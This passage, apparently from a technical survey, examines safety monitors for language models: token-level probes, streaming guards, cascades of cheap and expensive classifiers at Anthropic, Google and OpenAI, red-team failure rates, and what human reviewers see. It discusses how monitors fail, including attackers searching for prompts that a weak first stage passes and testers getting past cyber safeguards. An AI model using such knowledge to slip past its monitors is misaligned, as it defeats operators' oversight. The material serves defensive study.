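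Li and colleagues ran a cleaner test, because they kept the schedule fixed and changed the training. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5 at each of three sizes, one on whole responses and the other to score tokens. The table shows how often each version wrongly flagged a harmless response.

| Model size | Trained on whole responses, judging whole responses | Trained on whole responses, checking every token | Trained to score tokens, checking every token |
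|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.2% | 12.4% | 3.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| 7 billion | 6.7% | 36.8% | 2.3% |

Checking every token with a monitor meant for whole responses sharply increased false alarms, and the largest model did worst. Training monitors to check each token removed almost all of the increase and reduced detection only slightly. The 7-billion-parameter token monitor caught 97.2% of harmful responses, compared with 98.4% for the monitor meant for whole responses.

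The token monitors stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average, and stopped about half of the responses within the first 10%. These figures may overstate the monitors' performance, because an uncensored model wrote many of the harmful responses in the dataset and none of the harmless ones. A monitor could have learned to recognise that model's style.

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides contrary evidence from tests of Qwen3Guard on four collections of sensitive but harmless requests. The smallest generative version, with 0.6 billion parameters, caused unnecessary refusals in 17.1% of cases when it read the whole response. The streaming version of the same size caused them in 28.4%, although the Qwen team had trained it on token labels. The rate for the 8-billion-parameter streaming version was only 11.4%. Streaming therefore seems to increase unnecessary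 refusals for a small monitor, even with suitable training, but using a larger monitor can more than offset the increase.

Wang and colleagues note that a token monitor may block an answer about preventing overdoses at the word "overdose". In their system, when a small monitor flags a token, a version of the same model with an adapter predicts how the text will continue, reasons about the whole text and judges whether it is safe. The system stops the response only if both the monitor and this second check judge it unsafe. This cut unnecessary refusals from 28.7% to 7.2%. The model keeps writing during the second check, which can take up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, so users may see harmful material in the meantime unless the operator hides the new text.

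Yu and colleagues also object that token-level monitors have to run too often. This is a fair objection to a separate guard model, but it hardly applies to a probe. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes an Ant Group probe that scores every token for unsafe content and hallucination and adds less than 0.5% to the cost of serving the model.

### Accuracy on unfinished text

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares the whole-response and streaming versions on the same benchmarks. These are the average F1 scores of the 8-billion-parameter models. The averages use whichever treatment of "controversial" cases scored higher on each benchmark, or on each language in the multilingual sets, which inflates both versions' scores.

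| Text | Generative version | Streaming version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English responses | 83.9 | 81.1 | 2.8 |
| Chinese responses | 87.1 | 85.0 | 2.1 |
| Multilingual responses | 77.6 | 75.8 | 1.8 |
| English prompts | 90.0 | 88.3 | 1.7 |
| Chinese prompts | 85.1 | 84.4 | 0.7 |
| Multilingual prompts | 85.0 | 82.7 | 2.3 |

The Qwen team attributes the difference partly to the missing context. But the streaming version also loses 0.7 to 2.3 points on prompts, which it reads in full before judging. Part of the loss on responses therefore probably comes from using small classification heads instead of a written verdict, and waiting for the whole response would not remove that part.

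Reasoning text is harder to judge quickly. When responses included the model's reasoning, the streaming version detected unsafe content in about 67% of cases within the first 128 tokens, which take more than six seconds to write at 20 tokens a second.

The table below compares StreamGuard, Kavumba and colleagues' forecasting monitor, with the streaming version of Qwen3Guard. Both have 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard counts controversial text as unsafe. The timing figures come from the Qwen team's 813 unsafe responses, and the false-positive figures come from harmless responses that resemble unsafe ones.

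| | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard, streaming |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 on responses | 81.9 | 80.4 |
| Stopped on time | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Stopped late | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Missed | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| False positives | 4.5% | 4.6% |

StreamGuard missed about 40 of the 813 responses and Qwen3Guard missed about 64, with almost equal false-positive rates. StreamGuard's advantage is less clear at other model sizes. With 3 billion parameters, it stopped 92.4% on time, compared with 91.0% for Qwen3Guard with 4 billion. However, StreamGuard had more false positives (6.0% against 4.9%), and the two models had the same average F1.

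Most of these responses are already unsafe in the first sentence, so the test provides little evidence of how well forecasting works on responses that turn harmful halfway through, where it should help most.

### Delay and buffering

How long a reader waits depends on whether the model pauses during each check. Yu and colleagues work this out for an average response of 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with 36 milliseconds per check. If the model stops writing until each chunk has passed, the checks add

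16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds.

If the model writes the next chunk during the check, only the last check adds any delay, which is 36 milliseconds. This works as long as a check takes less time than a chunk. At 160 tokens a second, a ten-token chunk takes 62.5 milliseconds, so the check finishes first. At 320 tokens a second, a chunk takes 31.25 milliseconds, and each of the first 15 checks falls another 4.75 milliseconds behind. The total is then about

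15 × 4.75 + 36 = 107 milliseconds,

close to the 102.5 that Yu and colleagues got by simulating real responses.

These figures show when the response ends. Readers may care more about when it begins, and a buffer delays the start more than the end. The next table gives both times for the same response at 20 tokens a second, excluding the time the model needs to read the prompt.

| Arrangement | First words appear | Response complete |
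|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.05 s | 8.00 s |
| One check at the end, text hidden until then | 8.04 s | 8.04 s |
| Check after each chunk, model pauses | 0.54 s | 8.58 s |
| Check after each chunk, model keeps writing | 0.54 s | 8.04 s |

A reader would hardly notice the half-second delay in this example, where the chunks are short, but a first sentence of 40 tokens would keep the screen empty for two seconds.

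Token-level monitors can be fast enough to need almost no buffer. Kavumba and colleagues timed several at 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, which is 24% to 97% of the time Llama-3-8B takes to write a token and 2% to 10% of the time Llama-3-70B takes. An operator could hold back each token until the monitor has checked it, without noticeably slowing the text.

Holding back one token hides very little, though. If a monitor fires only after two unsafe tokens in a row, or ten anywhere in the response, the reader has already seen all but the last of them. How often the monitor checks and how many tokens the buffer holds back are separate choices, so a monitor that checks every token can also use a 40-token buffer. The buffer should be about as long as the passage the monitor typically needs before it fires.

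Stopping early also saves computation on unsafe responses. SentGuard had processed between 5% and 27% of the tokens when it first flagged a response, depending on the dataset, which saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per response. On a service where few responses are unsafe, that saving is small compared with the computation needed to check all the others.

### What the reader gets after an alarm

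The simplest action is to stop the response and leave the checked text on the screen. If the alarm is correct, the reader gets an incomplete answer without most or all of the harmful content. A false alarm cuts off a sound answer, so someone who asked how to help a friend after an overdose may see only the first two steps.

When few responses are unsafe, most of those a monitor stops may be safe. If 100 of 10,000 responses are unsafe and SentGuard performs as it did in its tests, it will stop about 90 of the unsafe ones within two sentences. It will also stop about 730 of the 9,900 safe ones at some point, or about eight for every unsafe one. Safe examples in such benchmarks often concern sensitive subjects, so the share of safe responses stopped should be lower in ordinary traffic.

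If a monitor forecasts the invented citation and stops the ankle answer at token 240, just before the citation appears, nothing in the text is false. The reader can't tell why the answer ended, and the only way to check whether the model would have invented the citation is to let it continue.

Withdrawing the text instead removes the visible fragment, including its useful parts. Other actions that Li and colleagues mention are replacing the answer with a refusal, generating a new one or switching to another model. All of these give the reader a complete reply, and generating a new answer only makes a harmless user wait.

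The Qwen team tested a version of this with CARE, a system that keeps the latest 40 tokens in a buffer. When the streaming Qwen3Guard flags the text as unsafe, CARE deletes the unsafe passage by going back to an earlier point, prompts the model to reflect on the problem and lets it continue, with up to five retries. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives these results for Qwen3-4B, with a larger Qwen model as the judge.

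| | Safe responses | Quality score | Extra tokens the reader waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning, no monitor | 47.5% | 50.0 | – |
| Without reasoning, with CARE | 85.7% | 66.4 | 70 |
| With reasoning, no monitor | 43.8% | 58.1 | – |
| With reasoning, with CARE | 72.0% | 67.8 | 101 |

With CARE, safety improved a great deal and quality also rose. At 20 tokens a second, the average extra wait is 3.5 seconds without reasoning and 5 seconds with it. A second judge, WildGuard, classified 95.7% and 88.9% of the responses with CARE as safe, so estimates of the remaining risk depend heavily on the judge. The results don't show how often CARE rewrote answers that were already fine, or how it compares with simply stopping the response.

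### When a good prediction makes things worse

A retry can also spoil an answer that would have been good. Evidence on how often this happens comes from agents, whose tasks clearly succeed or fail. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict from an agent's latest steps whether the task would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it hadn't seen. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or left the action in place and added a warning.

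They describe the effect with three rates. Let *p* be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and *d* the share of would-be successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

*p* · *r* − (1 − *p*) · *d*,

which is positive only if *p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence, an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% correctly without interventions and 35% to 39% with them. Interventions were 7.3 times as likely to make the agent fail a task it would have completed as to make it complete one it would have failed. They could therefore have helped only if the agent failed more than 88% of tasks without them (7.3 / 8.3), and it failed 36%. With the same predictor, GLM-4.7 lost zero to four percentage points.

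Better prediction would not have helped much. The Qwen-3-8B agent answered 57% correctly on its own, 51% with interventions guided by the predictor, and 49% with random interventions at the same rate. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that the three agents would have gained 4 to 8 points if the system had intervened only in runs that were going to fail. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have gained them 7 to 11 points, which suggests that an operator with spare compute should consider generating a second answer and choosing between the two at the end.

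Nearly all the damage came from interventions at the first two steps, where the agent often already had the right answer and abandoned it. Vasudev and colleagues therefore advise against intervening that early. But warnings can also come too late. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang and colleagues found that two older kinds of agent monitor caught 81% to 100% of failing runs on three benchmarks, but only just before the runs ended. Their own monitor, which can forecast failure within a set number of steps, warned earlier. Forecasting further ahead gave earlier warnings but caught fewer failures on some benchmarks. They measured only the warnings and say that controlled studies still have to test whether acting on them improves results.

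A small pilot can show whether intervention is likely to help. Vasudev and colleagues ran 50 household tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, with and without intervention. The agent failed on 89% of them. Intervention recovered 12% of the failures and spoiled 56% of the successes, so the break-even failure rate was 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) = 82%. The agent failed more often than that, so by the rule, intervention should have given a small gain. On all 202 tasks, the best form of intervention raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. The pilot's estimate of *d* was rough because each run had only about five successes that intervention could spoil.

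The same rule needs a change before it fits harmful text, because it gives interrupting a harmless answer the same weight as stopping a harmful one. In the SentGuard example, *r* is about 0.90 and *d* about 0.07, so the break-even point is 7.6% harmful responses, far above the 1% assumed there. An operator that blocks help with weapons may still be willing to interrupt eight harmless answers to stop one harmful one, but an operator that filters rude language probably shouldn't.

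## Combining cheap and expensive monitors

A monitor that stops eight harmless answers for every harmful one does much less damage if its alarm only triggers a second, more thorough check. Operators build such systems as cascades, in which the first monitor uses little compute and checks everything. This is usually a token-level probe or a small text classifier. It escalates the cases it flags to a second monitor, which uses more compute. Because the second monitor handles so little of the traffic, it can be a large model that reads the whole exchange and reasons before it answers.

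In a cascade, the monitor that uses less compute runs first, and it can have a much lower threshold than it could alone. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a false alarm at this stage only leads to extra computation. Their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%, but far more at rates of 20% to 40%, which would be too high if each alarm interrupted a user.

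### Two thresholds and a cost formula

Kramár and colleagues define a cascade by two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, on the first monitor's score *s*:

- *s* ≤ τ₁: no alarm
- τ₁ < *s* < τ₂: the second monitor decides
- *s* ≥ τ₂: alarm, without a second check.

With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.95, a prompt that scores 0.05 goes straight to the model, one that scores 0.6 goes to the second monitor, and one that scores 0.97 raises an alarm at once. An operator that doesn't want the first monitor to block anything on its own can leave out the upper threshold, as Anthropic does.

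If the first monitor costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂, and a share *f* of exchanges escalates, the average cost is

*C* = *c*₁ + *f* · *c*₂.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use this formula and measure *f* on harmless examples only, because harmful ones are a negligible part of real traffic. The formula assumes that escalated exchanges are as long as the others. If the 5% that escalate are four times the average length, the second monitor does about 20% of the work it would do on all traffic, so an operator should measure *f* in tokens.

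### Anthropic's two cascades

To reduce the cost of Anthropic's single exchange classifier, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller text classifier in front of a newer exchange classifier. The smaller one cost about a third as much, and they set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal tests. About 10% of traffic escalated. With the second classifier's cost as the unit, the average cost per exchange was

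0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433,

of which the first stage accounted for 77%. Halving the escalated share would have saved only 12%, so the obvious target was the first stage.

The production system of January 2026 uses a probe there instead. The probe costs almost nothing and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the cost is about

0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055,

roughly eight times less than before. Nearly all of what remains comes from the second stage, and halving the escalated share would now halve the bill.

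The whole system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but cascading accounts for only part of the reduction. Using the newer exchange classifier on everything would alone have cut compute threefold, largely because of a more efficient pipeline.

After an escalation, the probe still has a say in the verdict. The system combines the two scores, taken before the sigmoid, as

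*z* = 0.55 *z*_probe + 0.45 *z*_text.

Suppose the alarm threshold is 0 and the text classifier gives an exchange −4. If the probe gives it +3, the combined score is −0.15 and the exchange passes. If the probe gives it +5, the combined score is +0.95 and the system blocks the response, even though the text classifier scored it as harmless.

Anthropic ran this system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, scoring live queries without blocking any. It flagged 0.05% of the queries, about one in 110 of those the probe escalated. The table compares the system with its predecessors and gives costs relative to the original pair of classifiers.

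| System | Computing cost | Queries refused or flagged | Serious failures found by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then text classifier (production) | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

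The production system flagged slightly more queries than the two systems before it. The figures come from different periods, so the difference may not mean much. They also don't separate correct alarms from false ones. But even if every alarm was false, the production system wrongly flagged only one query in 2,000.

### How little one failure can show

A failure counted as serious if a single method got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, each in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one such method. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as the lowest rate of any system they tested, which is correct for the observed counts.

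With one event, however, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 8 million attempts to one in 36,000. The rates measured for all three older systems fall inside it. If the production system were exactly as weak as the cascade of two text classifiers, testers would expect 1.7 serious failures in 198,000 attempts, and the probability of finding at most one would be

e^(−1.74) × (1 + 1.74) ≈ 0.48.

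Even at the rate of the original pair of classifiers, they would have a 12% chance of finding no more than one. So the result is good evidence that the production system isn't drastically worse than its predecessors, but weak evidence that it is better. An operator might be satisfied with that, since the production system costs a small fraction as much.

The test conditions also changed between systems. Before testing the first cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old ones with their grading rubrics, and increased the rewards for methods that worked on many questions. Results also depend on who does the testing. Nobody in the reward programme found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the first cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

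### Why a probe and a text classifier make a good pair

Cunningham and colleagues also tested pairs of monitors on their recorded attacks by averaging each pair's scores. Together, the probe and the larger text classifier let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. Pairing the larger text classifier with the smaller one helped only modestly, although that pair takes more compute to run.

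They explain the difference by the Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly two monitors order the same cases. If *d* is the difference between a case's two ranks and *n* is the number of cases,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Suppose one text classifier ranks five attacks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 from most to least suspicious, and another ranks them 1, 2, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences between their ranks add up to 2, so their Spearman rank correlation, ρ, is 0.9. If a probe ranks the attacks 2, 1, 5, 3, 4, its squared differences from the first classifier add up to 8, so ρ is 0.6. In Anthropic's data, the probe was likewise less correlated with the larger text classifier than the two text classifiers were with each other.

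A second opinion helps most when it goes wrong in different places. If two equally accurate monitors have errors with variance σ² and correlation *r*, the error of their average has variance

σ²(1 + *r*) / 2.

Averaging removes only 5% of the variance at *r* = 0.9, 20% at *r* = 0.6, and half when the errors are uncorrelated.

The probe is useful to combine with the larger text classifier because it was nearly as accurate and its correlation with the classifier was low. Their mistakes may differ because the probe uses activations instead of text. Low correlation alone wouldn't be enough, since random numbers are uncorrelated with any classifier and adding them would make its results worse.

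Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks they used to evaluate it, which inflates the measured gain. Equal weights did almost as well for the pairs that included the probe, so the inflation is probably small. But the gain won't appear everywhere, as Gao's two agent tasks showed, so an operator should test the pair on its own data before deploying both monitors.

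### When a cascade beats its stronger member

A cascade can be more accurate than its expensive monitor alone, even without averaging the scores. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found this at some settings and attribute it to uncorrelated errors. Suppose an expensive monitor catches 90 of 100 harmful prompts and wrongly flags 100 of 10,000 harmless ones. A probe runs first and escalates 98 of the harmful prompts and 1,000 of the harmless ones. If the two monitors' errors are unrelated, the cascade catches about 88 harmful prompts and raises ten false alarms. The operator can lower the expensive monitor's threshold to catch more than 90 harmful prompts with fewer than 100 false alarms. But if the probe escalates every harmless prompt that the expensive monitor wrongly flags, all 100 false alarms remain, and the cascade saves money without improving accuracy.

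The cheapest first stage was also the best choice on a tight budget. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared a probe with a retrained copy of the protected model's last layer, each in front of a classifier as large as the protected model. Both reduced the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The retrained layer was generally more accurate, but they put its cost at 4.25% of the large classifier's, compared with 0.1% for the probe. With 5% of prompts escalated, the totals would be 9.25% and 5.1%. (Anthropic keeps the real costs confidential, so these are illustrative.)

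Google's cascade pairs a probe with a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues report that it had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. They also report that deferring to Flash on 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either monitor could reach alone. Deferring that many prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash under the cost formula, which is well above the reported fiftieth. The two figures may come from different settings, or the deferred prompts may have been unusually short.

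To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every prompt in a validation set to Flash. They then use the probe's score instead of Flash for more and more of the lowest- and highest-scoring prompts, at each step adding the group that saves calls to Flash with the smallest increase in error. Sometimes this reduces the error. Suppose that among the 1,000 lowest-scoring prompts, Flash wrongly flags four and correctly flags one attack. Releasing all 1,000 without calling Flash saves 1,000 calls, removes four false alarms and misses one attack. The error falls because they count a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

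Past a certain point, sending more prompts to the larger model made the cascade less accurate. Using the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage gave worse results than using Flash at every cost level, even though the comparison left out the cost of Pro's reasoning tokens.

The margins of error for most of these results overlap, so it is less certain that the cascade beats Flash than that it costs less. Kramár and colleagues also drew the cost curves by trying thresholds on the test data, which makes the best setting look slightly better than it would in use.

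McKenzie and colleagues got smaller savings. Their cascade sends a fixed share of cases, those closest to the probe's median score, to a language model and then averages the two scores. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the second stage, sending 40% of cases performed as well as running that model on every case and used about 2.5 times less compute. Combining the probe with a one-billion-parameter Gemma model also improved the results, even though that model did worse than the probe on its own. But no cascade beat the best result from the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

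Half the cases in their test sets were high-stakes, which probably explains part of the difference in savings. Live traffic usually contains many obviously harmless exchanges that a probe can screen out. Their selection rule is also hard to transfer to live traffic, because the median score in a balanced test set lies near the boundary between the two groups. If only one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the median exchange is plainly harmless, and the rule would send clear cases to the expensive monitor. An operator should place the band around the scores where the probe makes mistakes.

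### OpenAI's staged monitors

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier monitor that checks for help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The first tier is a set of fast classifiers that judge only whether a message concerns one of these subjects. If any of them flags the message, the system runs the second tier, a safety reasoner. This is a language model trained to identify which category of threat, if any, a response falls into. The system blocks the response if the category is high-risk.

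A topic is easier to recognise than harmful intent, so a first tier that detects topics may be harder to evade, but it also escalates far more harmless material. On a service for biology students, most conversations would go to the reasoner. OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard, a published model similar to its reasoner, can be slow and compute-intensive, so escalating that many conversations could be expensive. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still be more accurate than this kind of model.

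For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that read activations while the model writes. When these flag that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen and runs a separate check, then blocks the response or lets it continue. This delays only suspicious responses, whereas a buffer delays all of them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company has given its monitors more context for accounts it considers high-risk, so an account's history can affect how closely the system checks an exchange.

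The GPT-5.6 card gives the share of high-risk cases that the whole two-tier system caught in a deliberately difficult test set:

| Subject | Checking prompts | Checking responses | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If the overall figure counts cases that either check caught, and all three figures cover the same cases, the two cybersecurity checks missed nearly the same cases. Both missed 19.4% of cases, compared with about 5% (0.251 × 0.202) if their errors were independent. Checking the response after the prompt therefore added little protection there, probably because both checks rely on the same monitors. In biology, the misses overlapped less, but both checks still missed 5.2% of cases, compared with 1.3% if their errors were independent.

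The card gives no false-positive rate with these figures, so they aren't enough to judge whether the system makes a good trade-off. They also don't measure how well the system resists people who study it. The UK's AI Security Institute, which could read the reasoner's policy and chain of thought, got past the cyber safeguards in every round of testing before launch, often within hours. OpenAI then worked to fix the specific weaknesses, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

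OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two tiers, along with a new monitor for harmful actions that the model takes on its own initiative. The new monitor reviews the chain of thought and actions of agents that use tools, which OpenAI says takes significant compute. It can pause or end a conversation, but the agent keeps running during the review, so the harm may already have happened by then.

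### Harm that the first stage misses

The second monitor never gets a chance to judge what the first one lets through. If the first stage escalates 90% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches

0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%.

A perfect second stage would raise this only to 90%. Averaging the two scores doesn't recover the other 10%, because those exchanges fall below the probe's threshold and never get a second score.

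Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this by searching for prompts that the weak monitor confidently classifies as harmless. Their tests couldn't measure this risk because the recorded attacks were aimed at other classifiers. Testers did attack Anthropic's production system directly, which is better evidence, but Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether the one serious failure happened because the probe didn't escalate the exchange or because the text classifier then passed it. In the first case the operator should lower the escalation threshold or retrain the probe, and in the second it should improve the final verdict.

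When the first stage is a probe, escalating more exchanges adds fairly little compute and makes it harder for attackers to stay below the escalation threshold. On recorded attacks, a cascade of Anthropic's probe and text classifier outperformed the text classifier alone with a hundredth of the compute, which implies that about 1% of exchanges escalated. The production system escalates 5.5%, which still takes 18 times less compute than running the text classifier on everything.

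An operator can estimate what the first stage misses by having the second monitor check a random sample of the exchanges that weren't escalated. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day and escalates 55,000. Checking 10,000 of the other 945,000 adds 18% to the second monitor's work. If none of the 10,000 is harmful, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 of the unescalated exchanges are harmful, or about 280 a day. That is a weak guarantee if the service receives only 100 harmful exchanges a day. If daily samples turn up nothing harmful for 100 days, the limit falls to about three a day, provided that the traffic and the attackers' methods stay the same.

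Sampling more heavily just below the threshold finds misses sooner. Suppose 45,000 exchanges fall in that band and the operator checks one in five. If two turn out to be harmful, each stands for five, so the estimate is ten missed exchanges. In general, the estimate is

Σ 1/*q*_i,

where *q*_i is the probability with which the operator sampled harmful exchange *i*. If the cascade also found 90 harmful exchanges among those it escalated, the first stage's detection rate is about 90 / (90 + 10) = 90%. (This leaves out escalated harm that the second monitor missed.)

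The operator still has to sample the lowest-scoring exchanges, because any attack that the first monitor misses completely will be among them. If the operator checks 1,000 of the remaining 900,000, each harmful exchange found adds 900 to the estimated total, so the estimate can jump from day to day. It becomes usable only when the operator combines samples from many days.

The second monitor makes mistakes on the sample too. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag about ten of 10,000 harmless exchanges, which is probably more than the number of real misses in the sample. A person therefore has to confirm each flag before it counts as a miss. The estimate also leaves out harm that neither monitor recognises, unless people read some of the exchanges that both passed.

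An operator can fill part of the gap by running several hundred known attacks through the cascade and recording the stage at which each one got through. This gives a detection rate for each stage and each kind of attack without waiting for rare events. The test should use the complete live system, because Cunningham and colleagues found during development that faults in the surrounding software could let attacks through however good the classifiers were. Testing each classifier separately wouldn't reveal that an escalated exchange never reached the second one.

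## What human reviewers receive

Monitors block responses within milliseconds or seconds, too fast for a person to review them first. Reviewers usually decide afterwards whether the alarm was correct, what happens to the user's account and whether anyone else needs to know.

### From alarm to decision

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), after an automated system flags a ChatGPT conversation or account, a trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and looks at the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation or pass it on for more detailed review. OpenAI bans users for the worst violations and looks for their other accounts. It notifies the police if a threat to other people seems imminent and credible. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports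 OpenAI's own count of more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, with no breakdown.

Only some alarms reach human reviewers. According to Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, the company's staff may review an alarm when automated review is unavailable or its confidence on a complex case is too low. They confirm or correct the classification under predefined guidelines.

A reviewer can confirm that the monitor's classification is correct and still not know what to do. Suppose a monitor flags a request for an email that poses as a message from a bank. The user may be a fraudster or someone who runs phishing tests on an employer's staff. The email looks the same in both cases, so the reviewer needs the earlier messages.

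The operator may have to explain the decision months later, so it should store the text the monitor scored, the versions of the monitor and the policy, the score and threshold, any explanation the reviewer saw, and the reviewer's verdict and reason. The verdict on the monitor's classification and the action taken should be in separate fields. If a reviewer lets the phishing tester keep the account and the database records only "no action", retraining on that record will train the monitor to classify phishing emails as harmless.

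### Five ways to present an alarm

The table shows what different monitors might supply for the bank email, with made-up scores and wording.

| Material | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Response score with a category | "Fraud, 0.93" | which part of the response is the problem |
| Highlighted spans | "click here to confirm your account", in yellow | why these words matter in this conversation |
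| Curve of token scores | about 0.1 up to token 80, then 0.9 | which words stand at token 80, and what they mean |
| Written reason from a guard model | "The email impersonates a bank to collect passwords" | whether the guard model flagged it for that reason |
| Named rule | "Phishing: create content AND click or enter" | whether the monitor detected both elements correctly |

Reviewers can easily misread a score shown on its own. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence percentages in *When Should I Trust This?* Some thought the percentage meant the probability that the answer was right, while others thought it meant the share of the answer that was right or that came from its source. A reviewer could likewise think a score of 0.93 means a 93% chance of fraud, even if only 8% of the monitor's alarms are correct. Showing how often reviewers confirmed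 past alarms with similar scores would be more useful.

Token scores are easier to use when they are shown on the text itself. Obeso and colleagues illustrate their probe this way, with darker shading for higher-scoring tokens and none for tokens that score below 0.4.

A rule in Rozenfeld and colleagues' GAVEL system pairs a condition with the action to take when it is met, such as refusing. A reviewer can check the condition and the action separately and quote both to a user who appeals.

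### Experiments with moderators and programmers

No published experiment appears to have studied people who review safety alarms from a language model service. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes the wider research on overseeing AI as largely conceptual or limited to controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. The closest evidence comes from studies of moderators, programmers, students and paid online participants, and much of it is several years old.

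*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment, in which 25 professional moderators at Snapchat each judged 2,400 English posts. They saw a third of the posts alone, a third with the text of the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with tagged spans. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

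The tagged spans saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual 18.14 seconds, while the policy text saved no time. With the tags, 36% of the moderators were significantly faster, 52% were unchanged and 12% were slower. All the slower ones had seen the tagged posts first, when they were probably still getting used to the material. In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the tags, and 92% said they ignored the policy text or looked at it only when in doubt.

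Calabrese and colleagues also tested the effect of mistakes. In each condition, 10% of the posts were harmless, and another 10% were hateful but came with a wrong explanation. Accuracy didn't change significantly, even on these posts. This is reassuring about experienced moderators, but the study's explanations came from human annotations and were right far more often than a typical monitor's. The best available model for producing such tags had an F1 of about 53%. In a queue where 92% of alarms are false, nearly every highlight would mark harmless text, and reviewers might start ignoring them.

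Highlighting helped programmers only when it marked likely errors. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three pieces of faulty code written by OpenAI's old Codex model. One had no highlights, one had highlights on tokens that Codex had given a low probability, and one had highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit.

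| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a 10-minute limit | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26% | 65% |

The difference in time between the two kinds of highlight is statistically significant, but the differences in tests passed are not. The low-probability highlights often marked correct code, such as the word "def" at the start of a function, where Codex had several ways to continue. The likely-edit highlights had an advantage that a real monitor would not have, because they came from watching six other programmers repair the same code.

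In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested highlighting the low-probability parts of GPT-4o's advice in a study of 400 people. Half of the advice on logic questions was wrong. People who saw the highlights rejected more of the wrong advice on these questions. They also seemed to reject more of the correct advice, though that difference could be due to chance. A fixed reminder to verify the answer worked better than the highlights on the logic questions. Neither the highlights nor the reminder helped people tell good advice from bad when they estimated the number of beans in a jar.

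### What a misleading highlight does

Highlights can also make people accept errors. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) asked 63 students to check answers to maths and reading questions, with two minutes for each. Half of the answers were wrong. Some students saw highlights linking facts in the answer to facts in the question.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 62 s | 47 s |
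| Correct answers recognised as correct | 79% | 84% |
| Wrong answers recognised as wrong | 72% | 55% |

With about 31 people in each group, the gain on correct answers could easily be due to chance, but the loss on wrong answers probably isn't. If the true effects match the averages, highlights improve overall accuracy only when more than 75% of the answers are correct (17.4 / (17.4 + 5.7)). The share of correct answers in a review queue could be much lower. In the earlier example of a monitor for invented citations, 61% of the flagged answers were faulty, so the same effects would lower reviewers' accuracy by about eight percentage points.

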